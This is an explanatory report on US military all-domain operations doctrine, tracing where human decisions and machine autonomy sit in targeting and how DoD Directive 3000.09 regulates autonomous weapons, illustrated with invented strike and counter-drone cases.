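# Human Decisions and Machine Autonomy in Military All-Domain Operations Doctrine

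## What all-domain operations are and where decisions arise in them

All-domain operations are military operations in which one commander combines action in the five domains of land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. A force is "joint" when two or more services, such as an army and a navy, work in it under a single commander. In the United States, the services recruit, train and equip troops. Eleven combatant commands, most of them responsible for a region of the world, direct those troops in operations.

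All-domain operations build on the long-established practice of joint operations, but require forces to work together more closely and quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2022), a briefing for the US Congress, describes the slower arrangement that reformers want to replace. Land, air and maritime commanders each draw up a plan from the senior commander's intent, and their staffs fit the plans together, often by telephone. Commanders plan air operations 72 to 96 hours ahead.

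### Why planners wanted to combine the domains

That arrangement suited an enemy that came in large, recognizable formations. In the 1980s the US Army and Air Force developed a concept called AirLand Battle to counter Soviet tank armies. Airborne radar would spot reinforcements far behind the front, and long-range weapons would strike them before they arrived. The concept relied on a few costly sensor aircraft that sent their data to central command posts.

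According to the Congressional Research Service, China and Russia studied how the United States fights and armed themselves to counter it. Long-range missiles threaten the bases where forces gather, and advanced air defences threaten the tankers and radar aircraft that the rest of the force depends on. Jamming, which overwhelms radio signals with noise, cuts the links between sensors, headquarters and weapons. Planners call this combination anti-access/area denial.

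The proposed solution is to combine domains. If an air-defence battery keeps aircraft out, a cyber unit might blind its radar, or a ship might fire on it from a safe distance while a satellite supplies its position. The enemy then has more to guard against and less time to work out where the attack will come from. Combining domains also makes the operation more complex for the attacker. The Congressional Research Service warns that the US command structure is not organized for decisions of this kind, and that the speed and complexity of the technology can exceed human cognition.

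### From multi-domain operations to CJADC2

The US Army called its version of the idea multi-domain operations. Selzer (2024), in *Taking Cues From Complexity*, traces how the Army's concept contributed to joint all-domain operations (JADO), the version for all the services. JADO's premise is that victory will go to forces that can move between domains "at a speed which the opponent cannot match". Official manuals lag behind the concept. Selzer points out that the joint publications still treated land, sea, air, space and cyberspace separately in 2024.

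JADO is a concept for how to fight, and Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is the companion concept for how to direct the fight. "Command and control" means the authority and direction that a commander exercises over assigned forces. In 2023 the Department of Defense added "Combined", the military term for working with allies, to the front of the name, making it CJADC2. *Why 'JADC2' needs yet another 'C,' according to Pentagon officials* (Demarest, 2023) reports that Margie Palmieri, a senior official, said the department wanted to signal that it always fights alongside partners. GovCIO Media's *DOD's JADC2 Concept is Now CJADC2* notes that the strategy itself stayed the same.

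*Defense Command and Control* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes CJADC2 as a concept that should guide spending on many separate systems. Officials first promoted it as a way to connect "every sensor to every shooter", but a senior Air Force official told the auditors that people now largely view that goal as unrealistic and unhelpful. The Defense Department also used to compare it with Uber, saying that software would match a target with the best-placed weapon as the app matches a rider with a driver. The comparison leaves out the harder question of whether to attack the target at all.

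The effort's progress is difficult to establish. *Pentagon achieves 'minimum viable' version of CJADC2, Hicks says* (Demarest, 2024) reports that Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced a "minimum viable" version in February 2024. Fourteen months later, GAO found that the department still had no framework for tracking progress. The Watch's *Joint force, allies make progress on command and control modernization* (2026) reports that the effort moved from experiments to developing operational capabilities in 2025. That article appeared in a US military magazine and draws heavily on news releases from the services and their contractors, so it is not enough to establish how far the effort has come.

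### Sense, make sense, act

Planners want to be faster than their opponents. The idea goes back to John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who later described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A pilot sees another aircraft, works out what it is doing, chooses a manoeuvre and flies it. If one side completes the cycle faster, the other is still reacting to a situation that has passed.

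The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) has the same aim, to "act inside an adversary's decision cycle", but uses three functions where Boyd had four steps. Sensing means collecting data from every domain and sharing it. Making sense means analysing the data to understand the situation and predict what the enemy and one's own forces will do. At this stage, the department expects artificial intelligence to speed up the commander's thinking, and machines to extract and combine data directly from the sensors. Acting means making a decision and passing it on.

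Deciding, which Boyd treated as a separate step, has thus become part of acting. A person may make the final choice but know about the situation only what software selected and labelled one step earlier.

The department also expects its communications to fail in a serious war. It therefore relies on mission command, in which senior commanders state their intent and subordinates act on it when communications fail or there is no time to ask. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* rests on the same expectation and asks airmen at every level to be comfortable making decisions in isolation. The Department of Defense goes further by calling for "predetermined, pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities". Under such an authority, a senior commander decides in advance what a subordinate may do if a certain event occurs. A person still makes the decision, but before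 the facts of the situation are known. The department does not say whether software could hold such an authority.

### The steps of an attack

The U.S. Air Force defines targeting as selecting and ranking targets and matching a response to each. Deliberate targeting, one of its two forms, is used when there is time to put the target into a plan. Under the joint doctrine of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018), a board drawn from the staff and the component forces reviews a ranked target list, and the joint force commander then approves it or delegates the approval. Commanders also receive an estimate of the likely harm to civilians and their property, which they weigh against military necessity.

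Dynamic targeting is used for targets identified too late to include in the plan, and for planned attacks that have to change. It applies to both fixed and moving targets. The U.S. Air Force gives the example of a bridge that a ground commander wants to destroy at a set hour to trap enemy troops. If the troops advance faster than expected, the planned attack on the bridge becomes urgent.

For dynamic targeting US forces use six steps, which soldiers call the "kill chain", as The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)* explains; the U.S. Army gives them an appendix in its targeting manual. The list of steps grew out of a prediction that General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force chief of staff, made in 1996. He said that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000),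 "engage" and "assess" came later. Each step contains a decision:

- Find: someone, or some program, decides that a detected object might be a target and deserves a closer look.
- Fix: the staff decide whether the object is what it seems to be, and exactly where it is.
- Track: they choose which sensors will keep watching it, and which other tasks those sensors will drop.
- Target: the commander or a delegate selects a weapon, checks the strike against the law, the rules of engagement and the expected civilian harm, and approves or refuses it.
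- Engage: the crew or operator carries out the order, unless something in the last moments gives a reason to stop.
- Assess: analysts judge what the strike did, and the commander decides whether to attack again.

NATO's targeting doctrine (2016) records Italy's position that, in dynamic targeting, forces obtain positive identification of the target during the fix step. If they misidentify it, the officer who approves the strike may check the weapon and the expected damage carefully and still approve an attack on the wrong object.

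The rank of the person who decides varies too. Joint force commanders set the criteria for time-sensitive targets in advance, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff normally let component commanders change the plan within that guidance on the day it is carried out. Some decisions go up the chain of command instead. When a strike could harm civilians or property beyond a set threshold, the U.S. Air Force classes the target as sensitive, and national authorities must be notified.

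### Doctrine, policy, law and rules of engagement

The rules behind these decisions come from different authorities, and doctrine is the least binding of them. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff directs the preparation of joint doctrine, according to the preface to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Targeting* (2013), and each service publishes its own doctrine. Commanders follow doctrine unless they judge that circumstances call for something else. The preface in The Black Vault's copy of *Joint Publication (JP) 3-60, Joint Targeting* states that there is no intent to restrict how a joint force commander organizes the force and carries out the mission.

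Policy is stricter because Department of Defense personnel and agencies must obey the department's directives, including Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. But the department's leaders can rewrite these directives, and other countries don't have to follow them.

States make the law of armed conflict through treaties and custom, and it binds both states and the individuals who fight. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, and they may not launch an attack they expect to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. No directive or order can lawfully override these duties.

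Rules of engagement are orders from political leaders and military commanders about when, where and against whom troops may use force. The UK Ministry of Defence, in its summary of NATO air doctrine, lists them with the law of armed conflict as governing all operations. The rules may forbid what the law allows. So may a no-strike list, the register of places and objects that forces must not attack. According to a comment in the NATO doctrine, an entry may rest on policy alone, so striking it does not always violate the law.

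A sentence in a doctrine manual that reserves a decision for a commander is therefore weaker evidence of a limit than a directive or rule of engagement that does the same. Software may also come to manage rules of engagement. GAO lists the management of authorities such as these rules among the twelve functions that the department's October 2024 requirements set for CJADC2 systems.

### Machines and people in the chain

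Automation means that a machine carries out steps people specified in advance. Today an analyst in an operations centre may read data from several screens and type it into another system, which GAO calls the "swivel chair" approach. Software that moved the data by fixed rules would automate this task. Autonomy means that a machine chooses how to reach a goal in conditions its designers did not spell out, as when a drone plots a new route around an unexpected threat. The boundary between the two is blurred, and one machine can have functions on both sides of it. The same drone might navigate autonomously but fire only on a person's command.

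A weapon also differs from a system that gives advice. Under US policy, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from its operator. A decision-support system finds, ranks or proposes targets or plans but does not release weapons. Much of what planners want from JADC2 is decision support. According to the Congressional Research Service, algorithms would identify targets in sensor data and recommend the best weapon for each. Such a system can still affect the outcome considerably. In the same briefing, the Service cautions that commanders may not understand the recommendation or the process that produced it, and that the questions of who commands and how they command then begin to merge.

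A human decision point is a step in planning or combat at which a person must choose, approve or may veto before the process goes on. Three phrases describe where that person stands:

- Human in the loop: the machine does not take the action until a person decides.
- Human on the loop: the machine acts unless a supervising person stops it.
- Human out of the loop: the machine acts without a person's intervention.

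Each phrase describes a single action better than a whole operation. An officer may be in the loop for firing a missile even though nobody oversaw the sorting of sensor data that put one vehicle on the officer's screen and left out another.

### What speed does to the decision

Defence officials have argued that future wars may force leaders to make decisions within hours, minutes or even seconds, rather than the days the process takes now. General Mark Milley, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that JADC2 was about "dramatically increasing the speed of information sharing and decision making" (quoted in C4ISRNet, 2022).

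GAO reports that a targeting team of the XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice, processed 55 targets a day in support of one operation. Its officials believed that advanced AI tools could raise the number to 5,000. Over a 24-hour day, that would cut the average time per target from about 26 minutes to about 17 seconds, or to just under three minutes if ten teams worked in parallel. Processing a target is not the same as striking it. But US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, already reports a tenfold rise in the targets it can identify and act on in a day, after it adopted data tools from a Pentagon experiment.

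Some decisions can be made before this time pressure begins. A commander can settle the rules of engagement and the criteria for urgent targets days before anyone fires. Identification and the last look before a strike can't be settled in advance because they depend on what is there at the time. Aiming for speed raises the question of which decisions can wait for a person.

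## What US all-domain doctrine leaves to people and to machines

In November 2021 the US Air Force and Space Force published doctrine on their part in joint all-domain operations, which both services numbered 3-99. One appendix ranked ways of sharing control between people and machines on a six-level scale. The Air Force rescinded its edition on 22 January 2025 and moved the material it considered relevant into two other publications, so the scale cannot be assumed to be the current US position on which decisions must wait for a person. The Air Force's announcement does not cover the Space Force's edition.

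One successor, the U.S. Air Force's *AFDP 3-0, Operations*, has an appendix on all-domain terminology. According to the *AFDP 3-0 Summary of Changes*, the service added all-domain material there so that it could eventually retire 3-99. The other successor, *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025), covers who may decide what, and on whose authority. It has many pages on how authority passes between people but one paragraph on how people should work with machines.

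In April 2025 the Air Force added Doctrine Note 25-1, on artificial intelligence. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Smart Book* (2026), a collection of summaries, still listed it a year later. Doctrine notes have a modest rank and present doctrine that is still emerging. The chief of staff signs the two capstone publications, on the service itself and on mission command, and the head of the doctrine centre signs the operational ones.

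### Where the machine comes in

The U.S. Air Force centers command and control on a person, a "properly designated commander" who exercises authority over forces. The commander works in a cycle of understanding the situation, visualizing how it should end, deciding, and directing others. The Air Force treats deciding as a separate activity, and its description of that activity begins, "Commanders make decisions." The Defense Department's 2022 strategy for JADC2 had treated deciding as part of acting.

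Software is used earlier in the cycle, to prepare decisions that commanders then make. The Air Force expects AI to gather, combine and analyse streams of data and to help commanders find what matters in them. It also recommends modelling and simulation for choices such as apportionment, the division of the air effort among competing tasks. But it concedes that a commander in a crisis usually can't sort through vast amounts of data. The staff must filter the data with help from machine learning, and the commander then decides based on what is left.

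The Air Force has a more ambitious aim for the Advanced Battle Management System, its contribution to CJADC2. It wants an "AI-powered" system for rapidly detecting, identifying and engaging targets in every domain, but it does not specify which of those steps a person would perform.

The U.S. Air Force sets a limit on all this in its paragraph on human-machine teaming. It writes that machines may aid every form of military decision, but people should still apply "appropriate levels of human judgment", especially when deciding whether to use force. Directive 3000.09 sets the same standard for weapons. The Air Force extends it to any decision that a machine helps with, so it also covers the software that puts a ship on a target list.

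The Air Force sentence has less force, however, because it uses "should" and appears in doctrine rather than in a directive. The Air Force also does not explain what makes a level of judgment appropriate. An officer who approves a recommendation after looking at it for five seconds has exercised some judgment, and the paragraph gives a critic no basis for arguing that it was too little.

In the same paragraph, the Air Force tells commanders that they need a framework for using such systems, but it doesn't provide one there, or a scale like the six degrees of 2021. Instead, it says airmen should practise with their machines in training to learn how far to trust them and when to be sceptical.

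### Loops and the tolerance for error

Doctrine Note 25-1 comes closer to a framework. It describes the three familiar arrangements, with a human in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop, but includes a disclaimer that they are not endorsed policy. An officer can therefore use the terms to describe a system but can't cite the note as permission to run a weapon with nobody in the loop.

The note also bases the choice among arrangements on a task's tolerance for error, which determines how much human judgment the task needs. This is a better test than speed because it accounts for the consequences of a machine's mistakes, which can be minor or fatal in a fast task.

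The rule is hard to apply because the tolerance for error depends on how the output is used. Suppose a program sorts satellite images for a weekly report on shipping. If it mislabels a few vessels, an analyst corrects the report the next week. If someone connects the same program to a missile battery, a wrong label may kill the crew of a ferry. All-domain operations make this kind of reuse likely because they depend on sharing data widely. A commander who wants to follow the rule has to know every use of the output, including uses that began after the software was approved.

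An error rate that sounds tolerable can also mislead. Suppose a strait contains 200 ships, two of which are enemy destroyers. The program recognizes a destroyer 95 percent of the time and wrongly labels 2 percent of the other ships as destroyers. On average, it will flag 1.9 real destroyers and about four harmless ships. About two out of three flagged ships are then harmless, even though the program classifies about 98 percent of all ships correctly. That performance is excellent for deciding where to point a camera, but it would be disastrous for deciding where to send a missile unless a person or another sensor checked the result first.

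### Two words with two meanings

Readers familiar with the debate on autonomous weapons are likely to misread the word "control" in these texts. In that debate, and in scales of human and machine control such as the one from 2021, it refers to how closely a person directs what a machine does. The U.S. Air Force now uses it only for the authority a commander exercises over part of the activities of subordinates. For example, people commonly say that the crew of a radar aircraft controls the fighters it steers towards an enemy. Under the 2025 doctrine, the crew is doing battle management, and the commander who sent the crew has control.

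"Distributed control", the main subject of the 2025 publication, means giving more commanders the authority to run operations. It has nothing to do with how much people supervise machines. A machine can't hold control in this sense, whether or not its operator is in the loop.

The word "autonomy" causes similar confusion. The Air Force writes that its battle control centres, the staffed sites that watch over US airspace, can "operate autonomously" if they lose their connections, and that its 2015 doctrine described command as ranging from direct control to "total autonomy". In both cases the autonomous party is a group of people working without instructions from headquarters, whereas in the debate on weapons it is the machine. Greater autonomy therefore leaves more to human discretion when people have it and less when weapons do.

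### Authority granted in advance

In the U.S. Air Force, one senior airman commands the air forces in a theatre. That officer may let subordinate commanders, down to the head of a wing, plan and run their own operations, an arrangement called distributed control. Under decentralized execution, the people who carry out a mission may adapt their tasks as long as they serve the commander's intent.

For two decades US air commanders kept most decisions in one large air operations centre. An enemy with long-range missiles could paralyse the force by destroying that centre or cutting its links, so the Air Force wants to delegate authority before that happens. It still prefers to run operations from the centre when it can and distributes control only under certain conditions, though it hopes to make distributed control normal.

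Conditions-based authorities, which resemble the pre-approved authorities in the JADC2 strategy, let subordinates act when a set condition is met, such as the loss of communications, often for a limited time. The Air Force warns that a subordinate with too little authority may be driven to exceed it, while one with too much may launch attacks that conflict with everyone else's.

The condition in a conditions-based authority determines who decides, but not what they decide. The Air Force rejects an approach close to a set of rules that a computer could follow, such as "if the link fails, then fire". It writes that recent operations treated decentralized execution as "contracted decisions" of the form "if this, then you can do that", which is not what it intends. It wants commanders to tell subordinates the purpose, what they must do and what they must not do, and leave the rest to them.

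That difference matters a great deal for machines. Software can detect that a link has been down for twenty minutes more reliably than a tired officer can. It can also carry out a contracted decision, which is effectively a program. But the Air Force asks the subordinate to judge whether the task still serves its purpose. The commander who wrote the order could not have put that judgment into a rule, because nobody yet knew what the situation would be.

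The 2021 publication also covered command by negation, an older practice in which a subordinate announces a course of action and proceeds unless a superior objects. This saves time, but if the radio fails, the subordinate can't tell whether silence means consent or a lost message. The same problem arises with a human on the loop, because a broken link has the same effect as approval unless the designers have made the machine stop when it loses contact.

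It is uncertain how well any of this would work even between people. In an appendix, the Air Force asks what mechanisms prevent subordinates from misunderstanding the authority they hold. It answers in a footnote that none exist yet, and it recommends regular reviews, confirmation that orders have arrived, and back-briefs, in which subordinates explain the order to the commander who gave it. A back-brief tests whether a person has understood the order's purpose. The nearest equivalent for software would be a trial in the conditions the commander expects, which would show only how the program behaves in those conditions.

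### Who approves the target

Under the 2018 joint doctrine, the joint force commander approves planned targets and may delegate that authority. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) reports that the service revised its own targeting publication on 1 May 2026 to incorporate changes from joint targeting doctrine, including 50 revised definitions. The revision adds requirements for reducing and responding to civilian harm. It also stresses that dynamic targeting is a process and not a type of mission, so an aircraft on routine patrol may become part of that process.

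The U.S. Air Force also wants to widen the air tasking order, the schedule that tells each unit which missions to fly, into an integrated tasking order that would coordinate actions in all domains and from all the services. The U.S. Army already divides operations into the same activities as the Air Force (planning, preparing, executing and assessing), which should help. But an integrated order would make some decisions less visible, because the commander who signs it would be approving combinations of actions rather than a list of flights. In such a combination, a missile launch may make sense only if a cyber action has worked a minute before.

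In air defence, doctrine can divide the decision to use force. The air commander may delegate the authority to identify an aircraft, to commit fighters against it and to engage it, either together or separately. When identification is difficult, the lowest unit allowed to approve an engagement may be a control and reporting centre (a ground unit with its own radars) rather than the crew closest to the target.

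Doubt about a target's identity thus moves the decision up the chain of command, while lost communications move it down to whoever can still act. An enemy who jams radars and radios causes both problems at once, and the Air Force gives no general rule for which should take priority.

### A strike on a ship

An invented case shows how these rules work together. An enemy destroyer is heading for a strait that US forces have orders to keep open, and a civilian ferry crosses the same water. The joint force commander has a satellite that passes over every few hours, a drone that can watch one ship continuously, a cyber unit that can disrupt the destroyer's air defences for about five minutes, and an island missile battery that can sink the destroyer if those defences are down.

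The day before, the commander approves the rules of engagement and a tasking order that coordinates the four. The commander also grants a conditions-based authority. If the island loses contact with headquarters for more than twenty minutes, the officer in charge there may order one launch, only at the destroyer, only inside a marked area, and only if no civilian vessel is within five kilometres.

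The table lists every human decision point, first with all links working and then with the island cut off from headquarters but still in radio contact with the drone.

| Human decision point | Links working | Island cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Set the rules of engagement | Joint force commander, the day before | The rules stand, but no change to them can reach the island |
| Approve the tasking order | Joint force commander, the day before | The order stands, and the island can't receive amendments |
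| Decide what the island may do alone | Joint force commander, the day before | The authority takes effect after twenty minutes |
| Decide whether a ship that software flagged in a satellite image deserves a closer look | Analyst at headquarters | Nobody on the island, which receives no new images |
| Choose which ship the drone follows | Headquarters staff | Island staff |
| Identify the ship as the destroyer | Headquarters staff, using satellite, drone and radio-signal data | Island staff, using the drone's video |
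| Start the cyber action | Cyber commander | Cyber commander, who can't tell the island |
| Approve the strike | Component commander, with a lawyer and an estimate of civilian harm | Island commander, within the limits set the day before |
| Call it off in the last moments | Battery crew or any superior | Battery crew or island commander |
| Attack again | Component commander, after analysts report | Nobody on the island, because the authority covers one launch |

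People still identify the ship and decide whether to strike it or hold fire, so in that sense the doctrine works as intended. At headquarters, one group identifies the ship and another officer approves the attack, so the officer has a chance to catch the group's mistake. When these decisions move to the island, the same few people do both. They also have only one source of information, where headquarters had three, so it is harder for them to tell whether this is the right ship.

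The cyber action is the weak point of the plan. With working links, the cyber commander starts it when the battery is ready. Without them, the two commanders can't talk and must rely on times agreed in advance, say nine o'clock for the cyber action and two minutes later for the missile. If the ferry enters the area at one minute past nine, the island commander can still hold the missile. But if the cyber commander has called off the cyber action, the island commander won't know and will fire at a ship whose defences are working.

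The limits in the authority have a similar weakness. "No civilian vessel within five kilometres" protects the ferry only if someone can see it. A drone that keeps its camera on the destroyer may show very little of the surrounding water. A headquarters staff with a satellite image would probably notice the ferry. The condition is a good one, but the commander wrote it assuming that the people on the island would have a view they have now lost.

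Software is likely to fill the gaps. The U.S. Air Force recommends AI and human-machine teaming to help subordinates make decisions away from the centre. On the island, that might mean a program that labels the ship in the drone's video with a confidence score of 94 percent. The commander there would have little time and, unlike an analyst at headquarters, no other data to check the label against. The launch would still count as a human decision, but most of what the commander knew about the target would come from the program.

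### Whether authority can pass to a machine

If the drone carries its own missile and loses contact with the island too, a designer can have it fly home, keep following the destroyer, or attack. Does a doctrine that tells commanders to pass authority down when communications fail allow them to pass it to the drone?

Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, the delegation of control "is limited to commanders" because one commander delegates it to another. A drone can't be a subordinate commander, because commanders hold authority by rank or assignment and have duties that no machine could perform, such as looking after the morale and welfare of the people under their command.

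Mission command also seems to assume that subordinates are human. Its principles, as the U.S. Air Force summarizes them, include mutual trust, shared understanding, disciplined initiative and the acceptance of prudent risk, and the culture that supports it begins with character. Some of these words could apply loosely to a machine, as when we say we trust a bridge, but mutual trust requires the subordinate to trust the commander too, and it is hard to see what that would mean for a drone.

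The doctrine's wording is looser on execution. The U.S. Air Force separates decentralized execution from distributed control and does not confine execution to commanders. Its definition mentions "subordinate commanders", but its main example is the mission commander, an airman who leads a large group of aircraft and, despite the title, usually commands no unit. The Air Force also says that the "nodes" through which execution works may be "people, places, or physical objects", and that they operate using a commander's authority. Elsewhere it writes that "any other weapon system or entity" may stand in for part of the air control system if it is certified and has been delegated the authority.

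The definition of distributed control has varied. In the Smart Book's summary of the 2023 publication on mission command, commanders delegate authorities to "dispersed locations". The 2025 definition is more precise and has them delegate to subordinate commanders, although the older phrase still appears a page later.

The Air Force was most likely not thinking about uncrewed systems when it wrote "physical objects", although these passages, read literally, would let a weapon hold delegated authority to execute a mission. The literal reading is weak because every example the Air Force gives is a person, a crewed aircraft or a staffed centre. Military writers often use an aircraft's name to mean its crew, as when they write that a radar plane "directs" fighters. The Air Force also says that nodes should understand their authorities and their part in decisions, which makes sense as an instruction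 to a crew.

The doctrine neither authorizes nor forbids delegation to machines, though US rules can be explicit about delegation. By law, for example, a combatant commander can't delegate the basic command authority of the post to anyone, even another general. The Air Force has no comparable rule about software executing a strike. It calls for appropriate levels of human judgment and leaves the commander to decide what is appropriate.

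A deeper problem with looking for the limit in the rules on delegation is that a commander can obey them all and still leave the choice of target to a machine. A commander who fires a homing missile is using a weapon that steers itself, and delegates nothing to it. The drone can be described the same way. Before launch, the island commander could instruct it to attack any ship that matches the destroyer's radar signature inside the marked area during the next two hours. This would not break the rule that control passes only between commanders, because the commander would have transferred no authority. Yet if two ships matched the signature, software would choose between them.

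If the island commander gave the same instruction to a lieutenant in a patrol boat, the lieutenant might find the destroyer on fire, with its crew in lifeboats, and would be expected to see that the order no longer served its purpose. The drone's instruction is the kind of "if this, then you can do that" order that the Air Force considers too rigid for people.

The argument from rigidity may apply only to older drones. Current AI models can read an order written in plain language, including its statement of purpose, and could adapt a task to that purpose. If they did so reliably, the argument from rigidity would be much weaker, but the argument from responsibility would not. The Air Force holds that superiors remain responsible for the command when subordinates act on their authority. Subordinates are also responsible for their own actions, and a lieutenant who fires on lifeboats can be court-martialed.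 If a machine replaced the lieutenant, only the people who built, approved and deployed it could be held responsible for the attack, and none of them would have seen the lifeboats.

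## US rules on autonomy in weapons and their revision

Air Force doctrine leaves open whether a commander may launch a drone that will choose between two ships. US policy determines whether forces may field such a drone at all. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) governs how the department designs, tests, approves and uses weapons with autonomous functions. The department issued the first version in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. President Trump ordered another update in June 2026, but no revised text appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to US policy.

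### Who selects the target

The department classifies these weapons by what the operator does, however simple or advanced the technology. Besides the autonomous weapon system, which selects and engages targets without an operator once activated, it defines two others:

- Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system: an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.
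- Semi-autonomous weapon system: once activated, it is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes humans as "out of the loop" for fully autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for supervised ones and "in the loop" for semi-autonomous ones.

A specific group means particular targets, such as one flotilla of enemy ships, rather than a type of ship or a model of tank. A drone with orders to attack any ship that matches a destroyer's radar signature is therefore an autonomous weapon. If the island staff picked out one destroyer and fired a homing missile at it, the missile would be semi-autonomous. The department would classify it that way even if its seeker locked on only after launch, as long as the crew followed procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker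 will find only the chosen ship.

The same missile can therefore fall into either category. If a crew fires it at a lone ship whose position they knew a minute ago, the crew has selected the target. If they fire it into a crowded strait at a ship they last saw an hour ago, the missile will in effect choose from the ships it finds. The definition depends on what the weapon is "intended" to do, so the reliability of the classification depends on how crews habitually use the weapon. The department makes combatant commanders responsible for ensuring that nobody uses or modifies a weapon in a way that requires senior approval without getting it.

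### What the judgment standard requires

Both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This design requirement does not oblige a person to approve each target. A separate clause requires the people who authorize, direct or operate the weapon to use appropriate care and to follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

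A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, describes "appropriate" as a flexible term, because the right level of human judgment can differ between weapons, domains and even functions of one weapon. The Service adds that judgment means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control. A commander who studied a stretch of sea, set a time limit and then launched the drone might meet the standard, although nobody approved attacking the particular ship it hit. The flexibility makes sense because the rule has to cover both a missile interceptor and a minehunter's gun, but it also makes a breach hard to prove, as in the Air Force's doctrine.

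The directive does not ban any class of weapon. Michael Horowitz, the official who led the 2023 revision, told reporters this at the time and called the new text "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

The directive also contains no general rule that a human must be in the loop, although officials sometimes describe it as if it did. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official claims that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That is wrong on the ordinary meaning of the phrase, because the department defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no operator after activation. Perhaps the official meant that a person always decides to activate the weapon, but the phrase would then apply even to a landmine, which a person has to lay.

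### Testing and the senior review

Developers must test autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. They must look for unanticipated behaviour and show that they can quickly reprogram any AI with new data. Testing continues after the weapon enters service. If an update gives a munition a new operating state, such as a search mode between flying out and attacking, the new state needs its own tests. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require retesting the whole system.

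The aim is to minimize failures, which the department defines as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. The department gives no figure, so somebody has to decide how many mistakes are acceptable for each weapon, as with the Air Force's "tolerance for error".

One design rule affects what a weapon may do after it loses communications. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Losing the link doesn't trigger this requirement, so a drone that is still within its limits may keep searching for targets without an operator. If it can't stay within them, it has to break off, because it can't receive input.

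Most autonomous weapons also need a senior review, which takes place twice.

| Stage | Who must approve | What they verify |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design leaves room for human judgment, keeps engagements within set limits and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. Test plans exist, and lawyers have done a preliminary review |
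| Before fielding | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Demonstrations have shown that crews can exercise judgment with this weapon. Tests cover realistic conditions, operators understand its limits, someone is monitoring for changes, and the legal review is complete |

These officials approve a weapon and its intended use, not attacks. A service must obtain both approvals again if it later makes substantial changes to the algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or expects substantially different countermeasures, and the weapon therefore falls outside what the officials approved.

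"Fielding" covers any operational use, so a service can't avoid the review by calling a weapon a prototype. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count. The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group of officials from across the department, who advise programme managers on whether they need the review and what problems it may raise. Breaking Defense later noted that the directive had grown from 15 pages to 24 without any major new limits on development.

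### Exemptions and the waiver

Four kinds of system do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed craft;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

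The two exemptions for supervised weapons also apply only when the targets are equipment ("materiel"), not people. The Congressional Research Service says the review also covers some semi-autonomous systems, but the directive exempts these unless they can also work autonomously. Exempt weapons must still meet the judgment standard and go through testing and legal review.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The department does not define urgent need. A waiver removes the check by senior officials outside the service that wants the weapon, but the requirements for testing, legal review and human judgment remain because they also appear in parts of the directive that the waiver does not affect.

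### Three invented systems

Suppose the Army buys a gun to protect a base of 400 soldiers from small drones. Once its operator switches it on, the gun finds, selects and shoots at drones by itself, but the operator can stop it. The gun needs no senior review because it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon that defends a staffed base against equipment. The programme office should record that reasoning before development and again before fielding.

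The operator's supervision may be minimal. Twenty drones flying at 150 kilometres an hour cover the last two kilometres in 48 seconds. If the gun takes them one at a time, the operator has 2.4 seconds for each, which is enough to stop the gun when something is plainly wrong but hardly enough to judge every target. The exemption is easiest to defend when the targets are uncrewed and a delay in firing would kill people on the base. But the directive does not require the targets to be uncrewed, and on its wording alone a crewed helicopter would count as equipment. The Army would lose the exemption if it set the gun to fire at people climbing the fence.

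The senior review can't be the reason a gun like this one is delayed. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is trying to shorten the department's long approval processes for buying and fielding such weapons.

A loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds something to attack, is a harder case. In its normal mode, it sends video to an operator, who picks out one enemy radar vehicle. With only that mode, it would be semi-autonomous and exempt. But the manufacturer adds a second mode for use under jamming. When the link fails, the munition searches a 10-by-10-kilometre square for up to two hours and attacks any radar vehicle of a certain model. Because it then attacks a type of target rather than a vehicle the operator picked, the munition is an autonomous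 weapon and needs both approvals, even if crews rarely use the second mode.

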